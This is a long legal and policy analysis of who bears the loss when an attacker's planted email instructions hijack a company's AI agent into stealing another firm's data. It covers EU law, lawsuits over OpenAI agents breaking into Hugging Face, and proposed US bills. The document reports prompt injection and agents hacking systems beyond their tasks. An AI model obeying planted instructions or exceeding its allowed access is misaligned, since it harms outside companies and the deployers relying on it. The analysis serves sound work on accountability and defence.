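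Suppose D pays V $100,000 a year under a contract that caps V's liability at that amount. The theft of D's files and the code on its server cost D $400,000. Even if V's design was entirely to blame, D recovers at most a quarter of its loss. Many states won't enforce a cap against a seller that acted deliberately or with gross negligence (an extreme lack of care). D might therefore look for emails showing that V's engineers reported the exact flaw before the sale and that managers decided to do nothing.

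V's terms don't bind S, because S never agreed to them. If S wins $1 million from V, V must pay it and can then use the indemnity to demand the money from D. S benefits from being able to sue two companies, but D may end up paying what both owe. D can try to negotiate before it buys the agent, for example to remove the indemnity for attacks that exploit a flaw in V's product, though a small trading company probably won't have the bargaining power.

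### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853) settles several points that remain open in the United States. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive still covers earlier products. An update that substantially changes an older agent may bring it under the new rules, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

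Software is a product under the directive, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. This includes AI systems, and a company that develops one counts as a manufacturer. Information is not a product, which is roughly the distinction made in the mushroom case. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If V builds such software into an agent it sells, V is liable for the software's defects, but the volunteers who wrote it are not.

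A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, its ability to learn after its sale, and safety-related cybersecurity requirements. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design. According to the directive's introductory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. The recitals also state that a manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect, so V's warnings would help it less than in the United States.

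A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. V can't use this defence for planted instructions, which researchers and vendors have discussed publicly for years. V could still argue that the public isn't entitled to expect perfect resistance from any agent. A court would have to decide how much resistance the public is entitled to expect, and the directive gives no figure.

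The rules on evidence would help a claimant who can't examine how V's product works. Once the claimant shows that their case is plausible, a court can order V to disclose relevant evidence. If V refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. It also presumes a defect if V broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, the claimant need only show that this is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the model works, and V can try to rebut each presumption.

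V also can't reduce what it owes by blaming A, because under Article 13 a third party's contribution doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The injured person's own carelessness can reduce V's liability, for instance if they failed to install a security update. If M's model is also defective and made the agent defective, the claimant can recover the full amount from either V or M. If V is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the company that imported the product. Contracts can't limit any of these rights.

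These rules would help S if it could use them, but only natural persons (human beings) can claim. The directive also covers only death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. S is a company, its customer records are business data, and A copied them without changing them. Any one of these facts would defeat S's claim.

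| Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| S pays to investigate the copying and loses orders | No, because S is a company |
| The agent deletes S's customer records | No, for the same reason, and because they are business data |
| One of S's customers finds that A has their address | No, because a privacy breach alone doesn't count |
| An agent deletes someone's private family photos | Yes, if the agent was defective and recovering the photos costs money or is impossible |
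| A victim develops a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly, if they can prove the connection |

The customer whose address A now has may have a claim under data protection law, which the directive does not affect. S would have to rely on contract or national negligence law. A European deployer that built its own agent could face claims under the directive, because a company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. D bought its agent from V, and giving the agent a login does not by itself make D a manufacturer.

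### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In cases about the break-in at Hugging Face, American courts may soon have to decide how far an AI company is responsible for its agents. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed the first case against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows claims based on breaches of other statutes. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the state's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems or causing someone to access them, taking data and introducing a "computer contaminant".

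Lotz reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness. LASST points to decisions to disable the agents' safeguards and to set them tasks they couldn't solve as intended. The agents entered another company's systems, so LASST bases its claim on the work and resources it says the incident forced it to divert. Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to sue, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

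LASST also relies on a California law in force since January 2026. Under that law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

That law would also prevent D, V and M from escaping liability by blaming the agent. They could still blame A, because the law lets a defendant argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share responsibility. A claim under California's computer crime statute would still require proof of knowledge, and S would have to prove that V was at fault in some way that state law recognises.

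California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November for unfair competition and public nuisance, which is unreasonable interference with rights the public shares. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how securely it ran those tests. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigations, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

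The allegation about misleading statements could matter to vendors whose products attackers hijack. If V advertised that its agent was safe to use with untrusted email when its own tests showed otherwise, a regulator could sue over the advertisement without proving that the design was defective. Such a suit may be a more practical threat to V than a product liability claim from S.

Four nonprofits brought a third case in November, with some of the same lawyers as LASST. The defendants in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. All three cases are at an early stage, and the complaints contain only allegations. LASST and the four nonprofits want court orders restricting the companies' conduct, and the state also wants civil penalties. None of the cases is a claim by a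 hacked company for its losses, so even a complete victory might not show how much S could recover. The cases also don't depend on an outsider planting instructions.

### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic has had to describe its own exposure because it plans to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). One of these risks is that AI systems could take harmful actions "independently and at scale without human intervention".

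Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) reported in September, based on an earlier look at the prospectus, that Anthropic expects that customers and users may bring claims over its agents' actions. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*, the company also warned that such claims could be large and unpredictable, and that its contracts might not protect it.

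Anthropic does not admit liability in these statements. Companies list risks generously in a prospectus, partly because investors can sue over the ones they leave out. But the doubts about contracts are notable, because a model developer would otherwise want to tell investors that its customers had agreed to bear the loss.

### Dividing S's loss

Suppose the theft of S's customer records costs S $1 million, and S sues in a state that allows negligence claims for financial loss. D gave the agent a login with access to far more than the agent needed. V sold the agent without an approval step for exporting data, and M trained a model that was easier to hijack than most. S was not at fault. The jury assigns 50% of the responsibility to A, 30% to D, 15% to V and 5% to M. Another jury could choose very different percentages, since no formula exists for comparing a thief's responsibility with a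 careless company's.

A has disappeared, so the result depends on who bears his half. In some states, each defendant pays only its own share, which lawyers call several liability. In those states, S collects $500,000 and bears the rest of the loss itself. Under joint and several liability, S can collect the full $1 million from any defendant at fault, and that defendant can ask the others to contribute. The Restatement's rule helps S here, because a defendant that failed to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing must also answer for the wrongdoer's share.

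If D, V and M divide A's $500,000 in proportion to their own fault, a ratio of 30 to 15 to 5, D takes on another $300,000, V another $150,000 and M another $50,000. The last column of the table also assumes that S collects everything from D and that a contract caps what V can owe D at $100,000, including any contribution D seeks from V.

| Party | Share of fault | Each pays only its own share | D, V and M also cover A's share | The same, with V's cap |
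|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | $0 (owes $500,000) | $0 | $0 |
| D | 30% | $300,000 | $600,000 | $800,000 |
| V | 15% | $150,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| M | 5% | $50,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| S | 0% | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

In the last column, D pays S $1 million and recovers $100,000 each from V and M. D bears 80% of the loss although the jury found it only 30% at fault. If V had a full indemnity instead of a cap, D would bear $900,000 and V nothing. The cap makes no difference to S as long as D can pay. If D went bankrupt, S could collect the money from V, which couldn't use the cap against S and would be unlikely to recover anything from D.

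The percentages would change with the facts. If V had required approval for exports and D had turned that requirement off, V's share might fall to zero. If V had given D no way to limit what the agent could do with a login, V might deserve a larger share than D. M's share would probably grow only if M had hidden test results from V or helped design the agent.

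## Existing security duties and the case for a new duty of care

S's claims against D, V and M come mostly from judge-made law, and they may fail in many states because S lost only money. Legislatures have also imposed security duties on companies like these. If D broke one of these duties, S could use that as evidence of carelessness. But an injured person can sue for damages under only a few of them, and none was written with a company like S in mind.

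### The Federal Trade Commission and the Guess settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A deceptive practice misleads consumers about something that matters to them. An unfair practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

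Khanna takes the agency's 2003 settlement with the clothing company Guess as a model. A visitor to Guess's website had used SQL injection to read customers' credit card numbers. Khanna argues that the settlement gave developers a duty to defend against a common vulnerability, and that a similar duty may now apply to planted instructions because they are so well documented.

The settlement supports only part of that argument. The FTC charged Guess with making false claims, because the company had told customers that it kept their details encrypted. A company that promised nothing could not have faced the same charge. Programmers also had a reliable fix for SQL injection, which they don't have for planted instructions. Guess was responsible for its own website, so the FTC didn't have to choose between the company that builds a product and the company that uses it, as it would with V and D.

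FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide (2015) is better authority for a duty that doesn't depend on promises. Hackers broke into the hotel group's systems three times and stole card details belonging to more than 619,000 guests. The Third Circuit held that careless data security can be an unfair practice even when criminals steal the data. It described the test as a cost-benefit analysis, much like the Hand formula. On that reasoning, the FTC could act against a deployer that gave an agent access to thousands of customers' files and let it read emails from anyone.

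Even if the FTC won, S would probably get no money. Private parties can't sue under section 5, and in AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021) the Supreme Court held that the agency's main power to seek court orders doesn't let it recover money for victims. In LabMD v. FTC (2018), an appeals court threw out an order telling a company to run a "reasonable" security programme because it was too vague to enforce. The FTC would therefore have to spell out what D must do with its agent.

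The agency is now using section 5 to examine AI companies. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards. Two weeks earlier, Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor, had told senators that section 5 could be one basis for holding AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

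Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that legislators wrote consumer protection statutes to catch companies that cheat their customers, not companies that lose control of their software. The FTC can still use these statutes where a company misled its customers about safety. This is harder where the victim, like S, never bought anything from the company and never read its advertising.

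### Personal data in Europe and California

If D operated in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would impose a more direct duty. Article 32, in force since May 2018, requires companies that handle personal data to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the state of the art and the cost. The duty falls on D, which decides why and how it uses its customers' data, and also on V if V's servers process that data for D.

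The GDPR lets people whose data leaked sue for compensation, including for distress. In a 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the organisation has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it can't escape liability merely because a criminal did the damage. A well-founded fear that somebody will misuse the data can be enough for a claim.

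D's customers would therefore be much better off than under American negligence law, where they would have to prove what D did wrong. D would have to explain why an agent that reads strangers' email needed access to customers' files. S gains little, because the GDPR protects human beings and S wants compensation for its own business losses. The GDPR could even make S worse off, because S decided how to store its customer records, and the customers whose details A now has would most naturally sue S.

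California has a narrower version in its consumer privacy act, which lets residents sue a business whose poor security allowed a thief to take certain kinds of unencrypted personal information, such as social security numbers or medical details. Residents don't have to prove a financial loss, since the act sets damages of roughly $100 to $800 per person for each incident. The act usually wouldn't cover a list of names, addresses and past orders.

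### European rules on AI systems and software

The EU's AI Act addresses attacks on AI systems directly, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Article 15 requires such a system to resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves by exploiting its weaknesses, including with inputs designed to make the model make a mistake. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, have trained people oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

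D's agent reads mail and places orders, so it is probably not high-risk, however much damage it could do with S's login. If D's personnel department used the same agent to rank job applications, the stricter rules would cover that use. Most of those rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027.

If M's model is among the most powerful general-purpose ones, M must also protect it from theft and tampering and report serious incidents. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. They do little to prevent a well-protected model from following instructions in a stranger's email.

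The Cyber Resilience Act fits V's situation more closely. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whatever they are used for, though it may not cover an agent that runs entirely on V's servers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product. From 11 December 2027, the products they sell must also be secure by default, leave as few openings for attack as possible and have no known exploitable vulnerabilities.

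That last requirement will be hard for vendors to meet, because they know that their agents sometimes follow planted instructions, which attackers can exploit. Read literally, the requirement might keep every agent built on a language model off the market. Regulators are more likely to apply it to specific vulnerabilities that V could have fixed, such as an image link that leaks mail or a list of approved commands that includes a dangerous one.

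Neither act gives S a right to damages. Regulators can impose fines, and approved consumer organisations can bring collective actions, but S is not a consumer. National law sometimes allows a claim. In Germany, for example, a victim can sue over the breach of a statute meant to protect people in its position. S would therefore have to persuade a court that the security rules are meant to protect a customer's suppliers as well as the customer.

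### Reporting laws that start at catastrophe

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to Newsroom America, these are incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, or in which deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. California's law also covers some smaller incidents, such as a loss of control over a model, but only if somebody is hurt or killed. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

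D would have nothing to report, because it is not a developer. M might be large enough, but none of the agent's three acts comes near the thresholds. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 was far above the damage threshold, but it is still unknown whether planted instructions played a part. Even OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May 2026. The company said nothing about either incident until outside researchers found out.

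The thresholds matter to S because a victim can't sue over an intrusion it doesn't know about. When D's agent copies the customer records, S's logs record only D's login. A duty to report ordinary hijackings to the affected companies would help S more than a duty to report catastrophes to the state. Breach notification laws require some of this reporting, but they generally apply to personal data, so S might never learn that its prices or contracts were stolen.

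| Existing duty | Who owes it in the example | Who can sue for damages |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | D, V and M | No private party |
| GDPR, Article 32 | D, and V if it processes data for D | People whose data leaked |
| California privacy act | D, if it is large enough | Californians whose sensitive data leaked |
| AI Act's high-risk rules | V and D, for high-risk uses | Nobody directly |
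| Cyber Resilience Act | V | Nobody directly |
| California and New York incident reporting | M, if it is large enough | Nobody harmed by the incident |

### Four premises for a new duty

The argument for a new duty of care on deployers goes roughly like this:

1. Attackers are often out of reach.
2. Deployers choose what their agents can do.
3. Existing duties leave victims such as S without a claim.
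4. A new duty would reduce harm at an acceptable cost.

Few people would dispute the first premise, that attackers escape. The intruder at Cline was anonymous, and North Korea rejects the FBI's claim that a North Korean group carried out the October 2026 theft from Binance. But householders whose burglar is never caught can't make a neighbour pay for the loss. Most of them have insurance, and S could buy it too. If the attacker escapes, someone else must bear the loss, but the argument still needs a reason why that should be D.

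The second premise supplies one. D decided to connect the agent to S's ordering system, and S may not have known that software was using the login. One could fairly reply that V can prevent far more harm than D. Superhuman and Snowflake each protected all their customers by fixing their own product, whereas thousands of deployers would each have had to discover the weakness and work around it.

Small deployers also complain that they can't measure how often a model obeys planted text. Khanna cites a 2025 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which 79% of executives said their companies already used agents in some form. Many companies that now use agents have no security staff. However, a trading company does know that it needs S's system for placing orders and not for browsing S's customers. A duty on deployers would be reasonable if it covered decisions about what an agent can access and left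 the testing of models to V and M.

Several proposals in Congress put most of the burden on developers instead. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would class AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office, and this would settle one of S's difficulties. Developers would be liable for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that this and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Semafor, 2026). That proposal suits S well, since S is such a third party, but it is aimed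 at M and V, not D.

### Whether ordinary negligence is enough

The third premise is the most disputed. At the Senate hearing, Ohm praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old liability principles to new situations. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston Law Center sees plausible grounds for a negligence claim against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, because the company could have used a stronger test environment and monitored it more closely. If courts can already apply negligence law to agents that nobody hijacked, a statute requiring deployers to take care may seem unnecessary.

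This objection is right about the duty. A court that follows the Pennsylvania decision on stolen hospital data would have little trouble finding that D owed S reasonable care. S's main obstacle is the economic-loss rule, so a new statute that only repeated the duty of reasonable care wouldn't help S. To change the result, the legislature would have to say that victims can recover financial losses, and perhaps that a contract between the victim and the deployer doesn't bar the claim.

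Victims may not sue even when they have a good claim. Hugging Face decided not to sue OpenAI, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, cited a lack of resources. He asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power instead. A smaller company with a $50,000 loss would have even less reason to sue over disputed technical evidence. Fixed damages, or a rule making a losing defendant pay the victim's legal costs, might help such companies more than a new definition of carelessness.

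### Rules that go out of date

The evidence for the fourth premise is mixed. Some precautions clearly work and cause little disruption. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the defences stopped every attack tried on one model and interrupted only 9 of 899 ordinary tool calls. It is much less clear that the threat of liability would lead companies to choose these precautions. A manager worried about liability might require approval for every action, which looks careful in court but leads staff to approve requests without reading them, or might stop using a useful agent.

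A detailed rule can also become obsolete within a year or two. Suppose that in 2024 a legislature had required every deployer to install a filter that detects planted instructions. Many companies would have bought one and done nothing more. By 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had shown that a false claim of authority could get past such filters, so a company could have obeyed the law and still been vulnerable to planted instructions.

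Rules about permissions should last longer because they don't depend on recognising an attack. Computer scientists have recommended since the 1970s that a program have only the access its job requires. Following that advice would have protected S's customer records against A's email, and it will still be useful if attackers invent different wording. To avoid outdated rules, a legislature could write the general principle into the statute and leave the technical details to standards that an agency revises.

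### Who would pay under each proposal

Suppose the theft costs S $1 million, A has vanished, and S's state doesn't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss. The table shows who would bear the loss under each form of the new duty. It assumes that D can pay, that S was not at fault, and that V and M took reasonable care except where noted.

| Rule | D gave the agent far more access than it needed | D took every reasonable precaution |
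|---|---|---|
| No new duty | S | S |
| Khanna's negligence duty | D, if the duty covers financial loss | S |
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Possibly D, or V or M if their safeguards were poor | Possibly V or M if their safeguards were poor; D's position is unclear |
| Ohm's strict liability | S, because nobody was hurt | S |
| Strict liability that covers financial loss | D | D |
| Negligence duty with a safe harbour | D | S |
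| Negligence duty with compulsory insurance | D's insurer, up to the policy limit | S |

Khanna proposes a change to the CFAA and a negligence-based duty requiring deployers to provide reasonable protection against planted instructions. Khanna doesn't specify who could sue, and when discussing the Guess settlement refers to a duty that developers owe to "their users". S is not a user of D's agent, so a statute that let S sue would have to name outsiders whose systems the agent can reach. The amended definition of "exceeds authorized access", which is meant to close the gap left by Van Buren, might make it easier to convict A, who has disappeared, but it would not get S paid either.

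Khanna would also impose closer oversight on riskier agents, using the AI Act's list of high-risk systems as a guide. That list sorts systems by purpose, such as hiring or policing, so it would not cover D's agent. Khanna's other criterion, whether an agent can write data or run commands, is more useful, but it would also miss some dangerous agents. Superhuman's assistant, for example, leaked mail without having any tool for sending it.

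### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would amend the CFAA to make companies criminally and civilly liable when their agents hack. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote a day later that they planned to introduce it.

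*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, by the Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), describes three main parts of the bill. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases against both. Murphy has said that executives might go to prison.

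D's liability depends largely on what "knowingly" applies to. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, describes the operator's offence as knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss. If D needs to know only that it is running the agent, it meets that part of the test whenever it runs the agent. If D must also know how the agent will behave, as in 葉's version, D is liable only in a case like that of the manager who saw the copying and let it continue. "Recklessly" is a problem on either reading, because a program can't consciously disregard a risk. Courts would have to judge the agent's conduct as if a person had done it, or ask whether D itself was reckless.

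The developer's standard is also uncertain. Roll Call reports that Hawley wants to make AI firms liable for "reckless design", which requires awareness of the danger. "Should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are negligence terms. The difference matters because V may have overlooked a weakness that a competent engineer would have noticed. Negligence is an ordinary basis for making V compensate S, but a severe one for sending V's managers to prison. The CFAA's existing bar on lawsuits over negligent software design would also apply to S's civil claim unless the bill removed it.

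The senators were responding to agents that broke into computers during tests, with no outsider involved. A court would face a different question in a hijacking case, because A caused the break-in and D was one of his victims. A clear statute would specify whether an operator is liable when somebody else has taken over its agent. Such a statute might reasonably treat D more leniently than OpenAI, which had asked its models to hack something.

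### Strict liability

Under strict liability, S would not have to prove that D was careless. Ohm recommended that the senators impose it on AI developers and deployers, but according to LaCasse only for serious physical injury or death connected with an AI-related cyber incident. This could help a patient injured when a hijacked agent shut down hospital equipment, but not S. Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA for losses when an agent carries out a cyberattack. That would come closer to covering S's claim if businesses could sue too.

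A broader version would cover financial loss. Its main advantage is that a company would have to count the harm that remains after it has taken care. Suppose D's agent saves the company $100,000 a year. D has taken every precaution worth its cost, but the agent still causes other people an average of $150,000 of harm a year. Under negligence, D owes nothing and keeps the agent, even though the agent causes $50,000 more harm each year than it saves. Under strict liability, D expects to pay the $150,000, so it switches the agent off. If the remaining harm were only $20,000, D would pay it and keep the agent, because it would still gain $80,000 a year.

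The drawback of holding D strictly liable is that a careful D pays as much for each theft as a careless one, although a careful D should suffer fewer thefts. S also has less reason to restrict what its buyers can see if someone else will always cover the loss, so the rule would need to reduce S's compensation when S was careless. A legislature could place strict liability on V instead, since V can improve every customer's agent and spread the cost through its prices. But V can't stop D from giving the agent a login it doesn't need, and careful customers would pay higher prices to cover losses caused by careless ones.

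### Safe harbours and technical standards

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it has taken a list of precautions. Under one that Ohio adopted in 2018, a business can defeat certain negligence claims over a data breach if its security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework. A version for agents might list limited logins, restrictions on outgoing traffic, approval for exporting data, and logs. If D had taken all these precautions and A's email still succeeded, S would bear the loss. S would still have to prove negligence even if D had taken none of them, so a safe harbour helps victims only as part of a law that gives them a claim.

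A list would appeal to a small company because it offers certainty. D could hand the list to whoever installs the agent and wouldn't need to guess what a jury might think reasonable three years later. The list would have to come from a body that can update it. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a House bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler that would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write security standards for agents. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them.

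A bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a registry of trusted, secure agents at the FTC, according to his office (2026). NIST would identify ways for a user to give an agent permission for a limited task, withdraw that permission, and let others check what the agent did. Limited permissions would have stopped A from reaching S's customer records, and reliable records of each action would make it easier for S to prove whose instructions the agent was following. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists manipulation by prompt injection among the liability questions likely to arise under the bill.

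A safe harbour is dangerous if companies can qualify for it through paperwork alone. D might have a written policy of restricting logins but still let its agent use an administrator's account. The protection should therefore depend on how D had actually set up the agent on the day of the attack. It should also lapse once D learns of a specific weakness and does nothing. The manager who saw the weakness in Tuesday's log could not then rely on a certificate from the previous spring.

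### Compulsory insurance

None of these rules helps S if D has no money. Most countries deal with the same problem on the roads by requiring drivers to insure against harm to others. If D had to carry $500,000 of insurance before connecting an agent to other companies' systems, S could collect at least that much even if D went bankrupt. S would still have to show that D was liable, unless the legislature also created a scheme that pays regardless of fault.

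An insurer could judge the risk better than a small deployer can. It might charge less for an agent with a restricted login, or refuse to cover one that runs commands without limits. Insurers need a history of claims to set such prices, but they have little for planted instructions, partly because companies don't have to report most hijackings. Wider reporting would help with pricing too.

Insurers would worry more about many claims arriving together. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of causing a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, insurers can expect about 100 claims a year, and a year with more than 140 would be very unusual. But if all 10,000 use the same agent and one flaw exposes them all, insurers might pay nothing for decades and then face 10,000 claims, or $10 billion, at once. The average cost is the same, but a small insurer would not survive the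 bad year. A compulsory scheme would probably need a government backstop or a cap on total payouts. With a cap, S would again bear part of its own loss.
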